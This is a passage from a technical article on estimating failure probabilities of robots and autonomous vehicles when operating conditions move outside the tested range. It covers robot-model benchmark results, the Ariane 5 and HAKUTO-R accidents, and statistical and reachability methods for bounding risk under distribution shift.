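|---|---|---|---|
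| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 3.5 | 28.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 6.0 | 68.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 31.9 | 74.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 46.2 | 31.9 |
| ABot-M0 | 96.75 | 60.77 | 79.08 |

The last four models score within three points of each other on the standard test but range from 6% to 61% from changed robot starts, so a buyer could not have told them apart by the standard test alone. ABot-M0, the best of the five, still fails about twelve times as often from changed robot starts as in the standard test.

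One of its results shows that a system with a perfect record inside the tested range can still fail often outside it. ABot-M0 completed all 500 standard runs in the Object suite. If those runs were independent random draws, the clean-run formula from the previous section would put its failure probability below 0.6% with 95% confidence. But it failed 16.6% of its runs on the 2,518 LIBERO-Plus variants of the same suite, which include all seven kinds of change.

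The object layout column probably understates the effect of moving the target object, since it also includes variants that only add unneeded objects. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, adding objects reduced the performance of π0, UniVLA and three other models very little, while moving the target reduced it a lot.

Zhou and colleagues measured how far they could move an object before a model failed. For OpenVLA and π0, success fell to zero once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place. π0.5, a later version of π0, still had some success up to about 0.4 units. In the failed runs, the arm tended to reach for the object's old position. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the model still reached for its usual place and closed the gripper.

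This suggests why the standard test misses the problem. If the bottle is always in nearly the same place, a model that has memorised the movement succeeds as often as one that looks for the bottle.

Several variables can also leave their usual range at once. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 runs for each pair. It succeeded in 39% of runs with a changed robot start, 72% with a changed layout, and 24% with both. If the two effects were independent, we would expect about 28%. Success rates for most other pairs were also lower than expected under independence. Testing one variable at a time can therefore overestimate performance when several change together.

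### Changed cameras, lighting and instructions

The same five models had very different results when the start stayed as it was and something else changed:

| Model | Changed camera | Changed lighting | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8 | 8.1 | 23.0 |
| π0 | 13.8 | 85.0 | 58.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 88.7 | 79.5 |
| UniVLA | 1.8 | 69.0 | 69.6 |
| ABot-M0 | 65.67 | 94.92 | 83.86 |

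ABot-M0 scored less than two points below its standard score under new lighting and less than three points below it with new background textures. Its average over all 10,030 variants was 80.03%, which combines these small losses with the large ones from changes to the robot's start and the camera.

The small losses seem to have different causes. For lighting, Fei and colleagues point to a second camera on the robot's wrist, whose close-up view changes less when the light does. When they blacked out the main camera completely, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. This robustness is real, because the models have another source of information.

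The results for reworded instructions are less reassuring. When the testers deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite. When they instead asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero, because the arm usually fetched the original object. Rewording the instruction had little effect on the model's performance because the model was hardly using the instruction. A small drop in performance outside the tested range therefore doesn't prove that a system handles the variable well, since the variable may not matter until the task depends on it.

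Fei and colleagues then tried to fix these weaknesses by retraining a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful runs with changed cameras, lighting, backgrounds, image quality and wording, and with added objects. The new training data contained no changed robot starts. The model's score for changed cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its score for changed robot starts rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

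How the data was collected helps explain the omission. The researchers replayed the movements recorded in the original demonstrations in the altered scenes and kept the runs that succeeded. A recorded movement still works under a different lamp, but it will often miss if the arm begins somewhere else or the soup has moved. New starts are harder to add than new lighting because they require new demonstrations or a controller that can already succeed from those starts.

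### A model that learned by trial and error

Learning by imitating demonstrations may be part of the problem. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (November 2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues used trial and error, without demonstrations, to train a general-purpose language model to operate a robot. The model writes out its reasoning before each movement and then chooses where the robot's hand should go next.

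On standard LIBERO, the new model succeeds in 74.4% of runs and π0.5 in 96.9%. When LIBERO-PRO swaps the positions of the objects, which puts the starts outside the usual range, the new model's success rate drops 16.9 points to 57.5%, while π0.5's drops 76.1 points to 20.8%.

Tang and colleagues took the π0.5 figures from other teams' work rather than running the model themselves. Differences in the test set-up may therefore explain some of the gap, but are unlikely to explain all of its almost 37 points. They suggest that π0.5 repeats the movement it was shown, while their model reasons about the scene in front of it. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

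On LIBERO-Plus, changing the robot's starting state still lowers the new model's success rate by 36.5 points, to about 38%. No other kind of change lowers it as much. The average loss over all the variants is only 12.2 points, which understates this weakness. Variants with a changed starting state make up less than a sixth of the total but account for nearly half of the overall loss.

### How far the comparisons reach

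The benchmarks don't show whether the robot's starting pose matters more than lighting, because there is no common scale for comparing a turn of the elbow with extra brightness. LIBERO-Plus alters the arm's joint angles by a combined 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians, which would be at most about 29 degrees. It moves the camera 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or up to twice as far away. Ma and colleagues also warn that the categories differ in difficulty.

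The measured effect of a change can depend heavily on its size. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models under 22 kinds of change, each at three strengths. None of the changes involved starting conditions, but the method would suit those too. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its normal success rate under mild motion blur, 28.6% under medium blur and 2.2% under strong blur. Depending on the strength they chose, testers could present blur as a moderate problem or as a cause of almost total failure. A graph of success against the size of the change, like the one for moved objects in LIBERO-PRO, avoids this problem because it shows where performance drops sharply.

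The LIBERO-Plus percentages aren't estimates of how often a robot would fail in use, either. Fei and colleagues generated 2,000 variants for each kind of change, then removed those that all or most of their models could solve and balanced the rest. That left 1,550 variants with changed robot starts and 1,142 with changed lighting. This selection is sensible for a benchmark, which has to distinguish between good models, but no kitchen or warehouse has this mix of conditions. Using the scores to estimate the probability of failure in a real one requires the methods in the next section.

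These models were trained, as well as tested, on a narrow range of starts. Their losses show that a score from a narrow range can hide serious weaknesses, but not how common such weaknesses are in systems designed or trained for a wide range. The Thrower controllers got better at new starts as they practised from more of them. A conventional program that measures the arm's joint angles and calculates a path to the target might perform almost as well when the robot's start changes. The 36-point losses therefore can't be used to predict the loss for a car or an aircraft, but they give a validation team reason not to assume that it will be small.

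### Two accidents outside the tested conditions

Accident investigations provide different evidence because the conditions arose in real operation rather than being chosen by a tester. In the two cases below, the vehicle began its run normally and later met conditions that the tests had not covered.

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the loss to the units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software came from the earlier Ariane 4, and the failure unfolded like this:

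1. A routine for aligning the units before lift-off kept running during the first part of the flight. Ariane 5 didn't need it after lift-off.
2. The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a number above 32,767.
3. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value became too large.
4. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit then did the same for the same reason.
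5. The main computer interpreted the active unit's error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over. The rocket turned sharply and broke apart.

The problem was the later trajectory, not the start on the launch pad, because that trajectory was outside the range in which the software had been shown to work. The same code had worked on Ariane 4. Engineers had left this value unprotected because they believed, reasonably for Ariane 4, that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep it small.

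The project had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' requirements. Engineers simulated many complete flights, including some with abnormal conditions, but they used a computer model in place of the real units. Simulating more flights from more starts would therefore not have exposed the fault. The board concluded that testing a real unit with simulated Ariane 5 flight data was feasible and would have exposed it.

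In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander during the final descent. According to the company's account, *ispace Announces Results of the "HAKUTO-R" Mission 1 Lunar Landing* (2023), the lander flew over a crater rim, where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres. Its altitude sensor correctly measured the sudden increase in height. The reading differed so much from the expected altitude that a software filter, designed to protect against a faulty sensor, rejected it.

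From then on the lander relied on its own estimate of its altitude. When that estimate reached zero, the lander was still about 5 kilometres above the surface. It continued its slow descent until it ran out of fuel and fell.

ispace changed the landing site after completing the critical design review in February 2021. It ran many landing simulations before the attempt, but later found that they had not adequately represented the terrain along the new route. Varying the lander's initial speed or height in those simulations would not have put the crater rim under its path, because the terrain itself was wrong.

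## Carrying a failure probability over to a different distribution of starts

Testers often know how frequently a system fails under the distribution of starts they sampled, but need to know how frequently it will fail in operation. They can put a limit on the failure rate in operation without running the system again if they know how much more often each sampled start occurs in operation than in the study, and how often operation begins outside the sampled range.

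### The density-ratio bound

Let $q(x)$ be the study's density at a start $x$, $p(x)$ the density in operation, and $f(x)$ the chance that a run from $x$ fails. The failure probability is $\int f(x)\,q(x)\,dx$ in the study and $\int f(x)\,p(x)\,dx$ in operation. We can split the operating figure at the edge of the sampled range $R$:

$$P_{\text{op}} = \int_{R} f(x)\,p(x)\,dx + \int_{\text{outside } R} f(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

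Suppose operation makes no sampled start more than $M$ times as likely as the study did. Then $p(x) \le M q(x)$ everywhere in $R$, and the integral over $R$ is at most $M$ times the study's failure probability. Outside $R$ the study has no evidence about $f$, and the system might fail every time. That integral could therefore be as large as $\eta$, the probability that operation begins outside the range. This gives

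$$P_{\text{op}} \le M\,P_{\text{study}} + \eta$$

The invented car from the first section never failed at speeds between 20 and 50 km/h. No sampled speed is more than 1.5 times as likely in the town as in the study, and a quarter of approaches in the town begin above 50 km/h. The bound is therefore $1.5 \times 0 + 0.25$, or 25%, and the true figure is about 21%. The difference comes from speeds between 50 and 51.6 km/h, where the car stops in time but the study has no runs.

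$M$ grows quickly with the number of variables. If the variables are independent in both the study and operation, their density ratios multiply. Five variables that each have a largest ratio of 2 give $M = 2^5 = 32$, so a limit of 0.001 in the study becomes 0.032 in operation. If 2% of operational starts also fall outside the study's range, the limit rises to 0.052.

Ten times as many clean runs would cut the 0.032 to 0.0032 but leave the 0.02 unchanged. To reduce the 0.02, testers have to widen the range, which spreads their runs more thinly. Doubling the width of one variable's range halves the study's uniform density and so doubles $M$.

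The full factor of 32 can apply. Suppose the starts in operation are uniformly distributed over a region that covers half of each of the five ranges, and so 1/32 of the box. Only about 94 of 2,995 uniform runs begin in that region. If none of those 94 fails, they support an upper limit of 3.1% on the failure probability in operation, at 95% confidence.

If the variables are related in operation, multiplying their separate ratios gives the wrong $M$. In the earlier table of speeds and gaps, both variables were uniform in all three cases, so each had a ratio of 1. But when the gap depends exactly on the speed, every start in operation lies on a line through the box, and $M$ is infinite.

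The bound also requires $f$ to be the same in the study and in operation. Rain can change $f$, as in the earlier braking example. If testers varied the road surface, they can include it in $x$. Otherwise they have to count every wet start as outside the range.

### Reweighting recorded runs

The bound uses only the largest density ratio. Testers who know the ratio at every start can instead use the importance-sampling formula given earlier to estimate the operating failure probability from their existing runs. The study's distribution $q$ serves as the proposal, so each failure is weighted by $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$.

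Suppose the invented car has a fault that disables its brakes between 32 and 33 km/h, and 100 of 3,000 runs fail as a result. Those speeds are about 1.41 times as likely in the town as in the study, so the estimate for the town is $141/3{,}000$, or 4.7%. This is correct for failures caused by the fault. But the car also fails above 51.6 km/h, where the study has no runs to reweight, so it would hit the pedestrian in about 26% of approaches in the town.

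Reweighting also makes an estimate less precise. The *effective sample size*, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would give the same precision. For example, suppose a study draws starts uniformly, but in operation each variable's density falls linearly from twice the study's density at one end of its range to zero at the other. The effective sample size of 3,000 runs is then 2,250 with one variable, about 710 with five, and about 10 with twenty.

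Errors in the weights are harder to deal with, because more runs don't reduce them. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) proves that, when each outcome counts as 0 or 1, the resulting bias is at most the average absolute error in the density ratio. An average error of 0.01 could therefore shift the estimate by up to 0.01, which is ten times a target failure probability of 0.001.

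If no run failed, there are no weights to add up, so the estimate is zero for any operating distribution, even one concentrated in a corner of the box where the study had only three runs. Zero is this formula's best estimate of the failure probability, but it isn't an upper limit.

If operation stays inside the range, testers can get a valid limit from clean runs by discarding some of them. They keep each run with probability $w(x)/M$, regardless of its outcome. The starts they keep have the same distribution as in operation, so the clean-run formula applies to them. On average, $N/M$ of the $N$ runs remain. With 2,995 runs and $M = 32$, that is again about 94 runs, which gives a limit of about 3.1%.

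### A confidence bound for different test and operational profiles

Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, reach a similar result without discarding runs at random. Their setting is a nuclear protection system like the one at Sizewell B. Events that require a shutdown are called demands, and they fall into classes. The testers run $n_i$ tests of class $i$, and a share $p_i$ of demands in operation belongs to that class. The derivation assumes that:

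- Each demand belongs to exactly one class.
- Test runs are independent, which is reasonable here because the system resets after each shutdown.
- The testers recognise every failure, and there were none.
- Each class has the same failure probability $q_i$ in testing and in operation.

For a vehicle, the classes could be cells of the sampled box. The last assumption then requires either that starts within a cell follow the same distribution in the study as in operation, or that the system is equally likely to fail from every start in the cell.

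The derivation has three steps:

1. All the tests are clean with probability $\prod_i (1-q_i)^{n_i}$. For confidence $1-\alpha$, keep every combination of failure probabilities for which this is at least $\alpha$.
2. Since $1-q_i \le e^{-q_i}$, all of these combinations satisfy $\sum_i n_i q_i \le \ln(1/\alpha)$. This works like a budget: a class with many tests uses up more of it for the same failure probability.
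3. The failure probability in operation is $\sum_i p_i q_i$. To make it as large as possible, spend the whole budget on the class with the largest $p_i/n_i$, which has the fewest tests for its share of operation.

The result is

$$P_{\text{op}} \le \max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

If each class has the same share of the tests as it has in operation, this is $\ln(1/\alpha)/N$, almost the same as the clean-run limit. Otherwise, that value is multiplied by the highest ratio of a class's share in operation to its share of the tests. This ratio is $M$ computed over classes instead of single starts. A class with no tests uses none of the budget, so in the worst case every start in it fails and it adds its whole share $p_i$, just as starts outside the range add $\eta$.

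Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the bound with 3,000 clean tests in five classes:

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% |

If operation matched the tests, the 95% confidence limit on the failure probability would be 0.001. With the shares in the last column it is 0.051, or 0.040 if we solve the problem exactly instead of using the approximation in step 2. Class 3 causes nearly all of the increase. Its six tests produced no failures, but its failure probability could still be as high as 39% at that confidence level. Since class 3 makes up 10.2% of operation, it could add about 4% to the overall failure probability. An earlier formula by Ehrenberger gives 0.0021 for the same case, about a twentieth of the exact limit.

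A few extra tests of the right class make a large difference. If the testers add 300 tests of class 3, a ten-percentage-point increase in any one class's share multiplies the original limit by at most about 2.3. If they add 300 tests to every class, the original limit still holds after any such increase.

If testers know only that no class makes up more than a share $p_{\max}$ of operation, they need $(p_{\max}/t)\ln(1/\alpha)$ tests of each class to reach a target $t$. For example, if none of the crosswalk study's 32 bins accounts for more than a quarter of operation, a target of 0.001 at 95% confidence requires 749 runs per bin without a failure, or 23,968 in total. The result still depends on the assumption about starts within each bin.

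*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies Bayesian statistics to the same problem for self-driving cars. It treats two contexts, such as two seasons, as different distributions over scenarios. An engineer states a prior confidence that the failure probability is below a small value in each context, and the method combines this with the failure-free driving in both. The result therefore depends partly on the engineer's prior confidence, which Bishop and Povyakalo's bound doesn't need.

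### Guarantees for every nearby distribution

Sometimes testers can't divide operation into classes or calculate a ratio for each start, but are willing to assume that the distribution of starts in operation is close to the one they tested. They can then look for a guarantee that holds for every distribution within a stated distance of the tested one.

Many such guarantees build on *conformal prediction*, which *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains for autonomous systems. Testers score each of $K$ independent runs, for example by how close it came to a collision, with higher scores being worse. If a new run comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $K+1$ runs. Its score therefore exceeds the worst of 999 earlier scores with probability at most one in a thousand.

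The clean-run formula required 2,995 runs for a limit of 0.001 because its guarantee is stronger. The clean-run limit holds for at least 95% of the sets of runs that the testers might have drawn, whereas the conformal guarantee is an average over all the sets of 999 runs they might have drawn. Lindemann and colleagues also describe versions of conformal prediction that provide the stronger kind of guarantee but use a more conservative threshold.

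Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, extended conformal prediction to new data from a different distribution. They measure how different it is with an *f-divergence*:

$$D_f(p\,\|\,q) = \int f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right) q(x)\,dx$$

Here $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$, not the failure chance from earlier. The integrand is therefore zero where the two densities are equal. Choosing $f(z) = \tfrac12|z-1|$ gives the *total variation distance*, which is also the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. A failure is an event, so if the distance is at most $\tau$, the failure probability in operation is at most $\tau$ higher than in the study.

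#### A test on a quadcopter

Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, use this idea to calculate a region that will contain a system's whole path with a stated probability. If the region contains no unsafe states, the system is safe with at least that probability. The method works as follows:

1. Train a neural network on simulated runs to predict the whole path from its start.
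2. Calculate a region that contains every path the network can predict from the set of starts.
3. Simulate new runs and measure the network's largest weighted error in each.
4. Use conformal prediction to find an error margin that covers the desired share of runs, plus $\tau$ to allow for a different distribution in operation.
5. Widen the region by that margin.

The tests used a simulated quadcopter, whose neural network controller is meant to keep it hovering at a set height for five seconds, and an unstable oscillator. The random noise was then made stronger than in the calibration runs. The table shows how often the network's error stayed within the margin.

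| System | Noise variance, relative to calibration | Guaranteed | Without allowing for $\tau$ | Allowing for $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 1.8 times | 80% | 70.9% | 88.6% |
| Quadcopter | 2.2 times | 70% | 49.6% | 80.5% |
| Oscillator | 1.9 times | 77% | 55.7% | 95.9% |

The guarantee failed every time with the ordinary margin and held with the wider one. For the quadcopter, the final region contained all 10,000 test runs with either margin, presumably because the other steps had made it larger than necessary. For the oscillator, the region contained 56.5% of runs with the ordinary margin and 95.9% with the wider one.

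In these experiments, Hashemi and colleagues drew the starts uniformly from the same set before and after the shift, and their theory assumes that no start lies outside that set. The theory covers a change in how often each start within the set occurs, because it uses the distance between distributions of whole runs. If only the frequency of starts changes, that distance equals the distance between the distributions of starts.

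This kind of guarantee also can't show that the failure probability is $\tau$ or less. With $\tau = 0.02$, testers can claim a failure probability of at most 3% after about 100 calibration runs and 2.1% after about 1,000, but no number of runs lets them claim 2%. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) notes similar restrictions for software that predicts violations while a system runs.

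#### When the distance becomes infinite

The choice of distance is critical when the system operates outside the sampled range. A common alternative to total variation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which uses $f(z) = z\log z$. Some approaches in the town begin above 50 km/h, and the invented car's study never draws such speeds, so the divergence is infinite. It would be infinite even if only one approach in a million began above 50 km/h. A guarantee for distributions within a finite Kullback–Leibler divergence of the study therefore cannot cover this town.

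The total variation distance, which is never more than 1, is 0.36 between the study and the town, so the failure probability in the town is at most 36%. This limit is valid but weaker than the 25% from the density ratio.

The total variation bound is most useful when a small share of operation differs greatly from the study. If 2% of starts move outside the sampled range and the rest keep their relative frequencies, the distance is 0.02, and a study limit of 0.001 on the failure probability becomes 0.021. The bound is much looser when operation is concentrated in part of the sampled box. If operation uses only half of each of five ranges, the distance is 0.97 and the limit rises to about 0.97, while the density-ratio bound gives 0.032.

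Another option is the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, discusses alongside f-divergences. It allows every value to move slightly and a small share of values to move anywhere, so it too stays finite when values in operation fall outside the sampled range.

Distance-based guarantees can also be too cautious. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) points out that Cauchois and colleagues' method protects against the worst combined change in inputs and outcomes, without separating the two. If testers know that only the starts have changed, part of that protection is unnecessary.

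### When the ratio or distance is unknown

The main objection to these methods is that testers rarely know $M$, $\eta$ or $\tau$. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the shift is usually unknown in advance, although testers can estimate it from data. In their experiments, they chose a limit on the shift, adjusted the noise to stay within it, and checked with 300,000 runs. A team with that many runs from real operation could estimate the failure probability directly by counting failures.

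Testers can avoid the problem by randomly sampling starts from operation and running the system from each one in simulation. The clean-run formula then applies to the operating distribution without a density ratio. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.001 again takes 2,995 clean runs, but these include starts outside the old range in the proportion in which they occur in operation.

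*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) tests this approach on simulated power grids. Grid operators need to know whether losing any one line would overload another. A full calculation for every line is slow, so they use a quick approximation to decide which lines they can skip. Manoharan set a 15% limit on the share of skipped cases that would cause an overload.

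When the load changed, a rule calibrated on past data far exceeded this limit on two of the three grids, with overloads in 50% to 86% of the skipped cases. For each control decision, Manoharan's alternative runs the full calculation on a random sample of the current cases and uses the results to recalibrate the rule. The share of overloads among the skipped cases then averaged at most 2% on all three grids. Reweighting the old data would have required the density ratio between past and present, which Manoharan describes as the unknown quantity.

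The sample can be small if the limit is lenient. At 90% confidence, 15 cases without a failure are enough for a limit of 15%, and 45 for a limit of 5%. The method can still require many full calculations. When Manoharan replaced the grid's usual controller with one that minimised cost, the share of cases that would cause an overload rose from 30% to 61%. The old rule let through 16.6%, slightly over the limit. Fresh samples reduced this to 4.3%, but the method had to do the full calculation for 84% of all cases.

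A grid operator can list every line that might fail now, sample from that list, and calculate the answer before acting. A team testing a car can sample only from past trips, so its result applies to future trips only if the distribution of starts stays the same and the simulator is accurate. If traffic changes, or a software update changes how the car approaches crossings, the team needs a new sample.

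*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows which changes reweighting can correct and what drawbacks the correction has. The paper covers classifiers that answer only when they seem reliable enough. In one test, a classifier sorted users' requests and was supposed to be right in 90% of the cases it accepted. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of the total, its accuracy on accepted cases fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact ratios restored accuracy to 93.5%, but the classifier then accepted only 45.5% of requests.

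Reweighting couldn't help when the correct answers changed but the requests didn't, because every density ratio was 1. It would also fail for a car whose brakes had worn but which approached pedestrians at the same speeds as before. Fresh data did reveal the change. When the change was 5%, recalibration restored accuracy to 91.3% but roughly halved the share of requests the classifier accepted. When the change was 10%, the classifier accepted none.

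Waiting for a monitor to detect a change is also risky. With 2,000 checks, Priye and colleagues' monitor detected a 2.5% change in the correct answers only 11.3% of the time.

Some teams calibrate over a wider range of conditions than they expect in deployment. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) lets a robot's vision-language-action model refuse to act when its options look unsafe, and sets a limit of 0.05 on the violation rate. The median rate stayed between 0.027 and 0.044 in familiar conditions and under several changes to the tasks and the model's settings. It rose to 0.054 when a parameter called σ reached 0.21, and to 0.112 at 0.30. The paper recommends calibrating from 0.05 to 0.20 if testers expect σ to stay between 0.05 and 0.15. This margin protects against a small misjudgement of the operating range, but testers still need some idea of where that range ends.

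## Extending a result to untested starts from the system's dynamics

The methods of the previous section treat every start outside the sampled range as a possible failure. To extend a result to any of those starts, testers need to know something about how the system moves. Even inside the range, testers couldn't use clean runs alone to rule out the fault in the car whose brakes fail between 43.2 and 43.7 km/h. They also have to assume a limit on how much the outcome can change between nearby starts.

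### Covering a range with safety margins

Let $m(x)$ be the safety margin of a run from start $x$, such as the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. Suppose that moving the start by one unit changes the margin by at most $L$, which mathematicians call a *Lipschitz constant*. For any other start $y$,

$$m(y) \ge m(x) - L\,|y - x|$$

The right side is positive when $y$ is less than $m(x)/L$ away from $x$. One safe run from $x$ therefore shows that every start within that radius is also safe.

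The car's starting positions in the crosswalk study span 17.5 metres. Suppose each run keeps a margin of 3 metres, and moving the car's start by a metre changes the margin by at most 1.5 metres ($L = 1.5$). The radius is then 2 metres, so each run covers 4 metres of the range, and five runs can cover all of it, for example from 28, 31.5, 35, 38.5 and 42 metres. If the assumed value of $L$ is right, no start in the range fails. Without that assumption, five random runs with no failures would show only that the failure probability is below 45%, at 95% confidence.

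Testing five values of each of five starting variables takes $5^5 = 3{,}125$ runs. This assumes that testers have scaled the variables to equal ranges and that $L$ limits the change in margin when all five variables move by a unit together. If each variable can change the margin by 1.5 metres per unit on its own, their combined effect has to stay within the 3 metres of margin. Each variable then needs 22 values, which takes about 5.2 million runs in total.

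The argument also extends slightly past the edge of the sampled range, which is at 26.25 metres. The run from 28 metres covers positions down to 26 metres, a quarter of a metre past that edge. A run from the edge would cover positions down to 24.25 metres. To cover the earlier case of a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead, a run from the edge would need a margin of 16.9 metres. More runs in the middle of the range wouldn't extend this coverage, because it depends on the margin near the edge.

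We can check the answer with the earlier braking example, in which the car started from the nearest position and highest speed in the range and stopped with about 6.75 metres to spare. Starting one metre closer reduces the margin by exactly one metre, so $L = 1$ and the argument covers starts as close as 19.5 metres, which is exactly where this car begins to hit the pedestrian.

If disturbances also affect the run, $m(x)$ has to be the worst margin that any of them can produce from $x$, which a single run isn't enough to determine.

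### Measuring how runs spread apart

Rather than assume one value of $L$ for the whole range, testers can calculate how quickly neighbouring runs separate. Donzé and Maler, in *Systematic Simulation using Sensitivity Analysis*, draw a tube around each simulated path that is wide enough to contain every path from nearby starts. If $\xi_x(t)$ is the state at time $t$ of a run from $x$, the tube around the run from $x_0$ has radius

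$$E_{x_0,\epsilon}(t) = \sup_{d(x_0,x)\le\epsilon} d\big(\xi_{x_0}(t),\, \xi_x(t)\big)$$

This is the largest distance at time $t$ between that run and any run that began within $\epsilon$ of it. The algorithm uses these tubes to check whether the system can reach a set of bad states within a fixed time:

1. Simulate a run from the centre of the set of starts. If it reaches a bad state, the answer is "unsafe".
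2. Calculate a tube that covers all the starts around that centre. If it touches a bad state, mark the run as uncertain.
3. If no run is uncertain, the answer is "safe", because the tubes contain every possible path.
4. Otherwise, divide the region around each uncertain run into smaller cubes and repeat from their centres.
5. If the widest tube is narrower than a chosen precision $\delta$ and some runs are still uncertain, stop and answer "uncertain".

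To find the radius, the simulator calculates a *sensitivity matrix* alongside each run. Its entries give the rate at which each state variable at time $t$ changes with each starting value. If the system is affine, meaning that its rate of change is a linear function of its state plus a term that doesn't depend on the state, the tube's radius is exactly the size of this matrix times $\epsilon$. For other smooth systems, the error is at most $M\epsilon^2$ for some constant $M$, so halving the spacing between starts quarters this bound.

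Donzé and Maler tried this on an affine system with 50 state variables, two of which had uncertain starting values. When the bad states were far enough away, one run proved the system safe. When they moved the bad states slightly closer, the algorithm returned "uncertain" after 25 runs at a precision of 0.1, and found a real failure after 63 runs at a precision of 0.01.

The guarantee is weaker for nonlinear systems. Donzé and Maler also analysed two oscillator circuits and concluded that each would keep repeating its cycle within a fixed region. They concede that this isn't a formal proof, because they don't know $M$.

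With disturbances, the method takes much more computation. Dang, Donzé and colleagues point out in *Sensitive State-Space Exploration* that if testers divide the possible disturbances at each step into two groups, a run of $N$ steps has $2^N$ combinations to simulate. They therefore explore at random and calculate tubes only around runs that come close to a bad state. In one test, a simulated four-rotor helicopter had to keep its tilt below 0.15 radians despite an error in its measured rate of tilt. The tube around one path crossed that limit, so the algorithm returned "not robustly safe". When the algorithm finds no such crossing, it reports only that it found no violation, since it hasn't covered every path.

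### How fine the spacing has to be

Testers can also use a Lipschitz constant to choose the spacing before the first run. Cheng and Kumar, in *Sampling-based Falsification and Verification of Controllers for Continuous Dynamic Systems*, enlarge the set of unsafe paths by a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and then run a grid of starts and disturbances. If no run enters the enlarged set and the grid is fine enough, no untested start or disturbance can enter the original one. The grid is fine enough when

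$$\lambda\,\alpha_x + \gamma\,\alpha_u < \frac{\varepsilon}{L_b}$$

Here $\alpha_x$ and $\alpha_u$ are the largest gaps between the sampled states and between the sampled disturbances. $L_b$ limits how quickly the safety score changes from one path to another. The factors $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ limit how much those gaps can grow during a run. For $K$ steps of length $\delta t$,

$$\lambda = \frac{e^{L_x\delta t(K+1)} - 1}{e^{L_x\delta t} - 1}$$

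where $L_x$ limits how quickly the rate of change varies with the state. The run's length is in the exponent, so the required spacing shrinks exponentially as runs get longer.

One of Cheng and Kumar's examples shows how cautious this can be. A quantity $y$ starts between 0 and 0.1 and changes at the rate $0.2\,y\sin t^2$. The system is unsafe if $y$ is within 0.5 of 1 after nine seconds. In the original units, $L_x$ is 8.2 and $\lambda$ is about $10^{32}$, which makes a grid impossible. Nearly all of the 8.2 comes from how the rate changes with time $t$, although every run begins at time zero. When Cheng and Kumar measured $y$ in units a hundred times larger, $L_x$ fell to 0.28 and $\lambda$ to 1,340.

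A grid of about 140 starts was then fine enough for a tolerance of 0.5. But the run that started at 0.05 ended in the enlarged unsafe set, so the test was inconclusive. With a tolerance of 0.05, the chosen spacing required about 2,000 starts, and all of them passed.

A single run would have been enough, because the equation's solution shows that two values of $y$ are only about 12% further apart after nine seconds than at the start. Every run therefore ends below 0.113, far from the unsafe values above 0.5. Donzé and Maler's method would find this, because its sensitivity calculation is exact when the rate is proportional to $y$, as it is here. Cheng and Kumar's factor of 1,340 is much larger because it allows for the worst behaviour anywhere in the state space at every step, while the sensitivity matrix describes behaviour along the actual path.

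### Following a whole set of starts

*Set-based reachability* represents all the starts by one shape, such as a box, instead of simulating them individually. For each time step, it calculates a new shape that contains every state the system can be in at that step. If none of the shapes contains a bad state, no start in the original set leads to one.

Suppose a car starts between 26.25 and 43.75 metres from a crosswalk at 8.34 to 13.96 m/s. After one second at constant speed, it is between 12.29 and 35.41 metres away. A box with these distances and the original speeds contains every possible state, but it also contains impossible ones. For example, a car travelling at 8.34 m/s can't be 12.29 metres away, because it would still be at least 17.91 metres away after one second.

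The next step starts from this oversized box, so the error can accumulate. The result is still reliable when the shapes avoid the bad states, but when a shape touches one, the contact may be a false alarm. Donzé and Maler say step-by-step methods struggle with oscillators because of this accumulated error, since after one full cycle the shape may be too large for the method to prove anything.

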